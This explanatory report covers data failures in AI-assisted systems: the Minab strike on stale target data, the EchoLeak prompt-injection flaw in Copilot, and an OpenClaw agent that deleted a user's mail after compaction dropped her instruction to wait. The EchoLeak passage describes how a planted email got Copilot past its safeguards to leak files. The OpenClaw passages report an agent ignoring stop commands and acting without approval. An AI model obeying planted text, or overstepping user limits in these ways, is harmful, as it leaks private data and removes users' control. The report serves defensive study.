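The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed technical and operational risks to MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

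The dates don't quite support the many reports that blame old satellite pictures. The Decoder cites the New York Times as saying that the imagery used was seven years old, and a picture from 2019 would have shown the wall, the entrances and the playground. If the figure is right, the problem was that nobody with the power to change the entry examined the imagery to see whether the site was a school.

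In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets displayed repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". One source said "It was obviously old info" and that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. The New Arab and Common Dreams both relay the report.

Ordinarily, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. A separate step, target vetting, checks whether the intelligence about the target is accurate. US doctrine makes vetting optional, which is strange because all the other steps depend on the facts it checks. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Centcom did review targets before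 the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether that review included vetting. If it did, the bypassed alerts suggest that it did not cover every old entry.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, was the main program US forces used to plan the campaign. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and proposes an angle of attack and munitions, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer explained in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, scans and summarises documents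 for Maven.

Maven addresses a shortage of people. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones collected footage around the clock that nobody ever watched, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that adding language models raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

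None of this shows that Maven picked the school. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets and issued coordinates during the planning, but none of its sources said Maven had suggested this building. A former senior defence official told the paper that the US had been drawing up target lists for Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the site wasn't already on one. CNN's sources said Centcom created the coordinates from outdated DIA information, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

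Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is also not relevant here, because no report says that it misclassified an image of the school as a barracks. Air Force Times cites older Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts.

### Stale data or too much trust in AI

In March 2026 several reports blamed people. Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, wrote that analysts had missed changes in the imagery and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He thought AI would have been less likely to make this error. In April, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compared Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan that the military carried out without a language model. One killed at least 42 people at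 a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed 10 civilians in 2021.

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, described the unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the review cited flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), also mentions excessive trust in AI. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

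These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The March reports addressed whether a machine had mistaken the school for a base, and nothing published since shows that it had. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described people checking less because they thought a machine was checking. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond what those officials described.

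If, as Palantir says in its defence, Maven was never meant to find deficiencies in the intelligence, some Centcom staff were relying on a check that did not exist. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and looks for anything that would disqualify a target.

It is harder to say how much the pace of the campaign mattered. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement, even where it did not create the faulty intelligence. The bypassed alerts fit that argument well. But the false entry had also survived for about a decade without the pressure to strike 1,000 targets in a day. A slower campaign would have given the staff more chances to catch it, but they had already missed several.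 Minab is therefore fairly weak evidence about AI in particular, and much stronger evidence that a stored error can determine what all the people and programs that rely on it do.

### What the person approving the target could see

Nobody has published the file that the commander saw, and the Post could not establish who approved the target. Reports disagree about how the building was classified in the file, though any of the possibilities they raise would have looked like a lawful target. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area and wasn't sure whether the military had confused the two. The Decoder describes the old classification as a naval facility.

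Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the file. The same was probably true of the lawyers, since a lawyer can judge whether bombing a naval facility is legal but can't tell whether a building labeled "naval facility" in a file is one. Additional reviews add very little if every reviewer relies on the same entry.

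In the records, the school looked much like a sound target, except for the alerts. If CNN's sources are right, somebody senior could see that entries were old and needed checking. Such an alert would not have shown that the site was a school, and it presumably appeared on many entries for sites that were still military, but it was a good reason to check. The officials who bypassed the alerts therefore can't say that they had no way of knowing, although the commander who approved the target may never have seen the alerts.

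### Which checks would have shown a school

Several sources of information outside the target database could have exposed the error.

| Check | What it could have shown | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compare new satellite images with old ones | The wall, separate entrances and playground | Unclear whether anyone requested it (Albergotti) |
| Search public maps and business listings | A school on the site | Analysts missed the information or did not record it (Albergotti) |
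| Read the analyst's note from 2019 | Changes at the site | The note stayed in an unlinked tool (The Decoder) |
| Consult the list of protected sites | A school, if the list was current | The list was known to be out of date (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
| Ask a civilian-harm specialist | Possibly any of the above | No specialist reviewed the site (Erfan) |

The bottom two rows reflect decisions about staffing. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the office that had been updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected places, and the updates stopped. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Centcom's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one. However, a no-strike list can only include a school that somebody has already found, and the analyst's discovery might not have reached that list either.

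A fresh look at the imagery was the best of these checks, because it did not depend on any earlier American record. It also seems to have been feasible. If comparing two images takes an analyst half an hour (an invented figure), checking 1,000 first-day targets would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for a dozen people. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike. Since the school was a fixed building, analysts could have checked it weeks before the war.

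Checking targets against public maps would need less labour. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with a service such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. This would produce many false alarms, because military bases often have clinics, mosques and schools on or beside them. An enemy who knew about the check could also add fake schools to the map. But if an alarm only prompts an analyst to look at a recent image, a false one wastes only some of the analyst's time.

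This assessment depends little on hindsight, because the vetting step, the alerts and the practice of comparing images all existed before 28 February. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian, and the military has added more public information to the process. The public information is probably the more valuable addition, because software that rechecks a false entry may find no inconsistency in it. Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it finds another school, someone has to add that finding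 to the target record, which did not happen in 2019.

### Whether military rules reach the database

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, would not have prevented this strike. The 2023 version requires that systems allow people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates that people have chosen does not fit that definition. The directive does mention finding, cueing and prioritising targets for an operator, but as functions of a weapon system. Maven is a planning program that does not fire weapons, and the target database is even further from being a weapon system. If a commander approved the school as a target in the usual way, the strike included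 the human decision that the directive is meant to protect.

US policy separately requires a legal review before the military acquires a new weapon. Lawyers check whether the weapon would be unlawful in its intended use, for example because nobody can aim it at a specific target. An international treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, extends reviews to any new "means or method of warfare", but the US has not joined it. Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase covers software that only informs a decision, and a similar question arises about preparatory tasks under civilian AI rules. Even if the phrase does cover such software, a review might not have helped, because lawyers examining the target database in the 1980s could not have found an entry that became false some thirty years later.

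The law on conducting attacks covers the data used to select targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security argues that the school stopped being a permissible target once it was in civilian use and physically separate from the base, and that the DIA's classification was wrong. The duty to verify applies whether the error is in a card index or a language model. But the duty is vague because it doesn't specify how old an entry can be before it needs checking, and investigators usually decide what was feasible only after people have died.

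The best argument for extending weapons reviews to decision-support software is that people come to depend on it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record" in March 2026, which gave it long-term status. The commentary also calls for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A review before the war could have checked whether Maven detected outdated intelligence and made sure its users knew the answer. Centcom's staff would then have had less reason to expect Maven to warn them.

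There are serious objections to legally reviewing supporting software. Maps, spreadsheets and email also feed into targeting, so it is hard to say where such a review should stop. Maven changes constantly, and a full legal review of each version would have delayed the dozens of changes made after Minab, some of which may prevent another such strike. Maven might also well have passed a review that covered nothing else, since the false information came from elsewhere.

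RUSI, a British defence institute, publishes a different proposal, which is to move human judgement earlier, to a point when people have full information and no time pressure. This is sensible for many decisions, but it fits Minab poorly. People had judged the site early, with plenty of time, and may well have been right at the time. The building later became a school, which is why an early judgement needs an expiry date.

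A rule about the age of the data would be narrower than a review of the software and probably more useful. It could bar a strike on any fixed site unless an analyst had examined an image from, say, the previous 90 days, and the targeting software could block any target that lacked this check. The rule would mainly delay strikes on buildings, which don't move. A missile launcher that a drone spotted this morning would already meet the requirement. The rule would miss some changes, because an old barracks can look the same from above after a clinic moves in. It would also need an exception for emergencies. Officials who bypassed alerts for "expediency" might use that exception freely, so a named officer should have to sign for each target that skips the check.

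## Retrieval: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most AI assistants use stored data through retrieval, which selects a few passages from a large store and adds them to the model's input. The passages may be outdated or irrelevant, and an attacker may have written one of them. EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025, let a stranger's email steer a company's assistant towards the company's private files.

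### From a question to an answer

A language model has no built-in access to a company's private documents, so the software around it has to find the relevant text and add it to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

The work starts before anyone asks a question. A program cuts each document into passages, and a smaller model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a list too, and the system compares that list with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity:

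s(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, so a list doesn't score higher just because its numbers are larger. Real lists often contain a thousand numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose an employee asks about parental leave and the question becomes (3, 4). The 2019 staff handbook is (4, 3) and scores 24/25, or 0.96. The current handbook is (7, 24) and scores 117/125, or about 0.94. An invitation to the office party is (5, 0) and scores 0.6.

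The system then sorts the passages by score and keeps the top few. Some systems also search by keyword, or use a slower model to reread and reorder the shortlist. In this example, a system that kept only one passage would choose the old handbook, because the score measures how closely the subjects match and ignores age, author and truth.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that a passage is relevant. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that one OpenAI embedding model gave a score above 0.7 to a pair of phrases about greeting cards and the philosophy of science. A system that always keeps the top five passages will supply five even when the store contains no answer. Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's retrieval method.

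Finally, the software pastes the chosen passages into the prompt. Microsoft (2025) explains that the model receives this outside text together with the user's request. The model tends to treat a passage as fact because passages are there to supply facts, and it often has nothing to check them against. It may also treat a passage as an instruction because it was trained to follow requests in ordinary language. A database can separate commands from data by enforcing a strict syntax, but prose has no such syntax, and work email is full of requests.

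### A stranger's email among private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. To answer a question, it searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can use it, but an outsider can add text to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, exploited that difference. They sent an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked a work question, retrieval could bring in the email alongside internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions, found sensitive material in the rest of its prompt, and wrote an answer that leaked it to an outside server as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

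The attack was called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans the user's emails in the background. According to the more specific technical accounts, the attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email. The leak could include anything in the model's prompt at that moment, such as earlier chat messages and retrieved files.

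Retrieval therefore admitted the untrusted text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards around this stage. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited the sites from which the page could load content. The classifier did not recognise the email as an attack. The two output checks looked for particular forms of leak, and the researchers found a form that passed both.

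Neither output check examined why private material was leaving the company or whose instruction had caused it. The user could not easily tell either, because the answer did not name the email as a source and the only visible sign would have been something like a broken image. Microsoft does require human approval in some cases. For example, Copilot can draft an email, but only the user can send it. Displaying an answer did not count as an action, so it needed no approval.

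Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May, and fully fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said five months was a very long time for such a fix. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, reproduces Microsoft's entry for CVE-2025-32711, which describes the flaw in one sentence as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated it critical, said that nobody had exploited it, and published the notice only for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

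The notice gives few details about the repair. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot using outside communications in certain contexts. Those options restore a boundary at the retrieval stage, but they can also block useful work. A salesperson who wants Copilot to compare a customer's email with the draft contract needs both in the same prompt.

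Microsoft has since moved one check earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a feature, in public preview from July 2026, that quarantines emails containing planted instructions before they reach a mailbox, so Copilot cannot retrieve them. But the feature still has to recognise hostile emails, which the classifier failed to do in 2025, and if it quarantines a genuine email by mistake, it hides that email from the recipient.

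### How far one patched flaw goes

EchoLeak shows that a widely used product, built by a company with a large security staff and several layers of defence, could leak private data to an outsider because of what it retrieved, but not how often this happens. There were no known victims, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, although it judged that an attacker could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total. Aim sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution about Gruss's remark that he "would be terrified" to deploy agents.

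Willison (2025), a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, counted about a dozen earlier products with leaks similar to EchoLeak. He traces them to a combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed a command-injection flaw in Word's Copilot, which GCVE lists. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* reports another information-disclosure flaw. These notices show that Copilot has needed further repairs, but not that retrieval was at fault again.

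A check at the last step could have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot's output showed private data leaving the company, but Microsoft's checks were too narrow to catch it. A rule barring Copilot's answers from contacting any outside server would have stopped the leak without detecting the email. OpenAI's action reviewer also stopped nearly all of the synthetic injection cases described earlier. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack confined to another, but these examples show that the claim is too strong as a guide to prevention.

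Retrieval can also supply a wrong fact when nobody is attacking. If it draws on the 2019 handbook, the answer looks just like one based on the current handbook.

### Wrong data with no attacker

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how models respond when retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer a question. It found that the larger models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, did well with sufficient passages but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the passages lacked enough information. Those models are now old, and more recent experiments have mostly tested a related problem, in which a tool returns data that is wrong rather than incomplete.

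*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of this kind with 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which makes 2,000 cases. Some faults produce a visible error, such as a missing page, while others return data in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can affect only the first call or every call. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route, or stops when the task has become impossible.

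The table gives the average recovery rates for nine models whose prompts warned them that tools might fail.

| What the tool returns | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| A visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible but corrupted data | 28% | 18% |

Agents recovered worst when corrupted data stayed corrupted. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong and about 6% when a tool silently returned bad data. The warning raised the 6% to more than 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 7% to 43% when the corruption affected only the first call, while MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery.

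The tools are simulated and every test case contains a fault, so the figures don't measure how often agents fail in daily use. A careful reader can spot a negative stock count, so much of the failure in ToolMaze is inattention. The effect of a simple warning supports this interpretation.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested faults that don't show in the service's reply. Their agents had to count how many of a catalogue's 400 records met two or three conditions. In a typical fault, the service ignored one condition and returned a count that was too high but believable. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong number in 74% of the faulty runs. Three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59% to 89%, and Sol, the most accurate version when the service worked, had the highest rate.

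Such faults are easy to find outside the laboratory. The researchers sent slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research services, and 11 of them returned a normal-looking reply to at least one request. Some ignored a misnamed filter. One count was 691 times too large, and a person reviewing the agent's answer would see only that number.

### Labelling text and keeping it apart

One defence against planted instructions is to tell the model where each passage came from. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, puts markers around outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside it. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. Microsoft also acknowledges that each method can affect how well the model does the user's task.

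Labels can easily be faked or lost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a test in which a single planted line defeated a simple check of sources in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged, because the check trusted what the text said about its own origin. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it fixed the problem. Labels also have to stay attached whenever text is rewritten, including when an agent saves it to long-term memory. If a summary of twenty internal documents and one outside email takes the lowest level of trust among its sources, the whole summary becomes untrusted. Summarising the email separately avoids this, but it separates facts that the user may want to see together.

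A firmer approach keeps the untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In FIDES, a Microsoft design, the harness can replace a tool's output with a placeholder, so the planning model can pass an email along without reading it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's toolkit for building agents in May. Microsoft also advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to keep untrusted data out of planning. Shah and Kathrotia report that a related system, RTBAS, blocked every targeted attack in a standard set of tests with a small loss of usefulness. The loss would be larger for an agent that must act on incoming requests, since it can hardly plan a reply to a customer's complaint without knowing what the customer wants.

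None of this helps with an honest error. The 2019 handbook would carry a label marking it as a trusted internal source, and so would an outdated entry in a military target database. Because the label records only where text came from, somebody still has to check whether the text is true.

### Asking a second question

To catch silent faults, Dip and colleagues have the harness send the service extra queries and check whether the results are consistent. Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, of which 30 are from the liver. An agent searches for human liver samples, but the service ignores "liver" and returns all 120. The harness then requests human samples that are not from the liver, and all human samples. A working service would return 30 liver samples and 90 others, which add up to the total of 120. The faulty service returns 120 for every query, so its liver and non-liver counts add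 up to 240 instead of 120.

How the harness handles that discovery matters a great deal. The next table compares the average of the seven open-weight models with GPT-5.6 Sol. "Wrong" means wrong answers when the service had a silent fault, and "correct" means correct answers when it had none.

| Treatment of a suspect count | Open models, wrong | Open models, correct | Sol, wrong | Sol, correct |
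|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 98.6% |
| Model told to run the check itself | 56.2% | 76.6% | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| Harness warns the model | 70.1% | 86.3% | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Harness warns, and the model may say it can't tell | 18.2% | 83.5% | 2.3% | 86.1% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The open models usually reported the count even after a warning that it had failed a test. Sol responded to warnings, perhaps too strongly, because it then got fewer answers right when the service was working. Withholding the count worked for both the open models and Sol.

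The drawback of withholding the count is that it loses correct answers in the faulty runs. In 96% of those runs, the open models said that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. For every 100 faulty lookups, the user loses 14 correct answers and avoids 72 wrong ones, which is worthwhile unless wrong answers are nearly harmless. If a quarter of all lookups were faulty, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of its tasks and get about a quarter of those answers wrong. With the count withheld, it would answer 67% of its tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong.

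This check is not fully independent, because the second question goes to the same service as the first, so a service that is consistently wrong will pass. In tests on six new kinds of fault, the harness reduced wrong answers only from 61% to 24.5%, and it also roughly halved correct answers, from 39% to 19%.

If another source is available, a system can use it instead of refusing to answer. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents a program that learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program warns the agent and lists other tools it could use. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test, the warning without the list of tools gave no benefit. Agents completed 74 of 114 fault-free tasks both with and without the program,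 though five tasks went better with it and five went worse. The added text increased the cost of running the model by about 7%, while having a second model review each call increased it by nearly 500%.

The program is weakest on plausible text, which is most of what assistants like Copilot retrieve. In tests with faults modelled on real incidents, it detected 25 of the 30 that appeared in structured values, such as a number out of range, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text. Testing the finished task also missed many errors. The agent carried a corrupted value forward in about one in five of the runs that the researchers could trace, and roughly two-thirds of those runs still passed the test.

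For structured requests, a much simpler check is sometimes enough. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong instructions for nine real public services, and the open models answered wrongly 90% of the time. Checking each request against the service's published list of permitted filters before sending it cut that to 21%, which matched the full system's result. It also raised correct answers from 3.5% to 71%, because an agent that learns its request was malformed can fix it and try again.

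## Memory: the inbox that an OpenClaw agent deleted

An agent can also fail because it loses information it had earlier in the same session. This apparently happened in February 2026 to an agent that Summer Yue had connected to her email. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. Her agent ran on OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers and direct through a chat app. She told it to wait for her approval, but it started deleting her mail without asking. Her post about the incident drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

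### What Yue reported

For weeks Yue had tried the agent on what she called a toy inbox, where it suggested which messages to remove and she made the decision. Then she gave it her real inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her instruction, which asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to".

A screenshot of the chat shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. to describe what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. One included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list, and another included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer, a Mac mini, and shut down the processes by hand. Windows Central's *Meta's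 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. She may have recovered some of them, since at least one command moved mail to the trash.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. She posted the chat but not the summary that would confirm this. The keep list fits her account, because it suggests that the agent still had its working notes while it ignored the rule. Other causes are also possible. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts when Yue added this one, so it may have treated her permission for those accounts as covering all of them. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had removed every such instruction she could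 find in the agent's configuration files, but she told a commenter that she might have missed one and had not figured that part out. The agent later apologised for breaking her rule, but the apology is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write one from the complaint alone.

Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked, because OpenClaw's code recognises that word. Her messages were longer, so they presumably went to the model as ordinary conversation. A release dated the day after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). "Stop don't do anything" may still fail, because the code recognises a phrase only when it is the whole message.

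Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the weeks of success. Those weeks were poor evidence of the agent's reliability. If the toy inbox never filled the context window, the agent never compacted anything, so the trial did not test the part that she thinks failed. Running it longer would not have changed that.

### How compaction loses a rule

The *Compaction* page in OpenClaw's current documentation describes the process in detail. Some of the steps may have changed since February, but most agents follow similar ones.

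The harness measures the session in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and normally starts compaction when the session fills about three-quarters of the window. It may first give the model a silent turn to save lasting notes to a file. It then keeps the most recent part of the history word for word (about 20,000 tokens by default when the user starts the compaction) and asks a model to summarise everything older.

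That request has its own limit of about 40,000 tokens, so in a long session even the summariser does not receive everything. OpenClaw gives half the space to the newest of these messages, a quarter to the user's older messages, a tenth to the oldest messages of any kind, and the rest to samples from in between. The summary, limited to 16,000 characters by default, then replaces the older history. The full transcript stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it.

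Yue gave her instruction before the agent read a large amount of email, so the instruction would have been well outside any recent stretch by the time the window filled. The quarter now reserved for the user's messages should help such a rule reach the summariser, but the summariser can still leave it out. OpenClaw also checks some summaries and asks for corrections. If the corrections fail, it stores the best summary it has, a fallback the documentation calls "deliberately lossy", and warns the user.

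### Recreating the case

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an inbox of 460 emails, most from the Enron archive. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent's history was compacted once, at 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told it to keep going but never approved a deletion.

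The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them. That number fell to 13 when the scripted user restated the rule in the first message after compaction.

The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These figures are less reliable than 100 sessions would suggest, because Wang and colleagues did only 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each one five times with slightly different wording.

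*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern with seven models and different rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its full history, but after compaction the models broke the rules 30% of the time. In some cases, a separate model checked whether the rule was still in the summary. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the checked cases where it was missing and in none where it was still there.

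Restating the rule is close to an ideal test of whether an upstream fault determined the action. It prevented more than half of the bad sessions, so losing the rule mattered a great deal, but the other 13 still went wrong. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summary may have contributed even in these sessions, because at least one summary had changed the task to deleting promotional mail and spam, which a single reminder might not override.

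A second model reviewing the agent's actions from the compacted history would have seen only that the user wanted old mail gone and the agent was removing it. It would have needed the user's original messages from disk to find the instruction to wait. Compaction can therefore hide an instruction from both the agent and its reviewer, and a harness can prevent the reviewer from missing it by providing the original messages.

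### How often rules disappear

Wang and colleagues also tested the summaries on a larger scale, with a suite called ConPact. They call a rule like Yue's a side constraint, meaning an instruction about how to do a task that stays in force on later turns. They wrote 15 of these rules, covering the agent's actions, what it may reveal, how it must work, which of several equal options it should prefer, and how it should format its answers. They planted each rule in 50 long histories of ordinary chat, 50 of tool use and 50 of web research, which made 750 cases in each setting. After compaction, one model judged whether the summary still contained the rule, and another chose between a response that obeyed the rule and one that broke it.

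The compactors kept 17% of the rules on average. Two simple methods that don't write a summary kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the condition.

The length of the history explains part of the loss. One compactor wrote about 530 tokens for a history of 10,000 and about 630 for a history ten times as long, so it had to fit far more material into nearly the same space. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% with short histories and fell as they grew. Retention also depended on where the rule appeared. The same compactor kept 36% of rules planted at the start of a long tool-use history, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Users can make a rule more likely to be kept by calling it important or repeating it, but neither guarantees it.

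Planted rules are unusually easy to lose because they are unrelated to the conversation around them, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 rules that people had written in real software requests. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these. The model still chose the compliant response 80% to 86% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% when it received a reminder. Many of these rules probably describe what a careful programmer would do anyway, so losing them often does no harm. An instruction like "Wait until I tell you" is different, because an agent trying to be useful has no other reason to wait.

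Wang and colleagues propose storing the rules separately. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting rule into a registry, which the harness adds to the end of every summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the planted rules and raised compliance from about 54%, little better than choosing at random between two options, to between 93% and 96%. A similar method, which Chen calls constraint pinning, brought violations back to zero in the main tests and added only about 47 tokens to the agent's history.

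Rules about actions survived least often in the registry, at 88%. A user who relied on the registry alone to prevent deletions would face a roughly one-in-eight chance that the rule was never recorded there.

### Why good scores hide the loss

Developers can easily overlook this problem, because an agent that has forgotten its rules may still do the job well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming and research tasks and varied how soon the harness compacted their history. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse on one set of tasks when the harness compacted its history early.

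The summaries preserved the rules much less well than the scores. In a benchmark called ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a piece of software from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Its instructions forbid copying the original or using the internet, and require its own version to be original work. On average, the first summary lost about one of these three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. Each summary built on the one before, and nothing restored a lost rule. The rules were lost even though the harness included an explicit instruction to preserve constraints.

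Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is kept. The agent's code and notes are in files, so it can reread them after a compaction and carry on, but the rules appeared only in the opening message. The score counts how many tests the finished program passes, and a downloaded program would pass at least as many as one the agent wrote. Salle and colleagues also suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include a rule against cheating.

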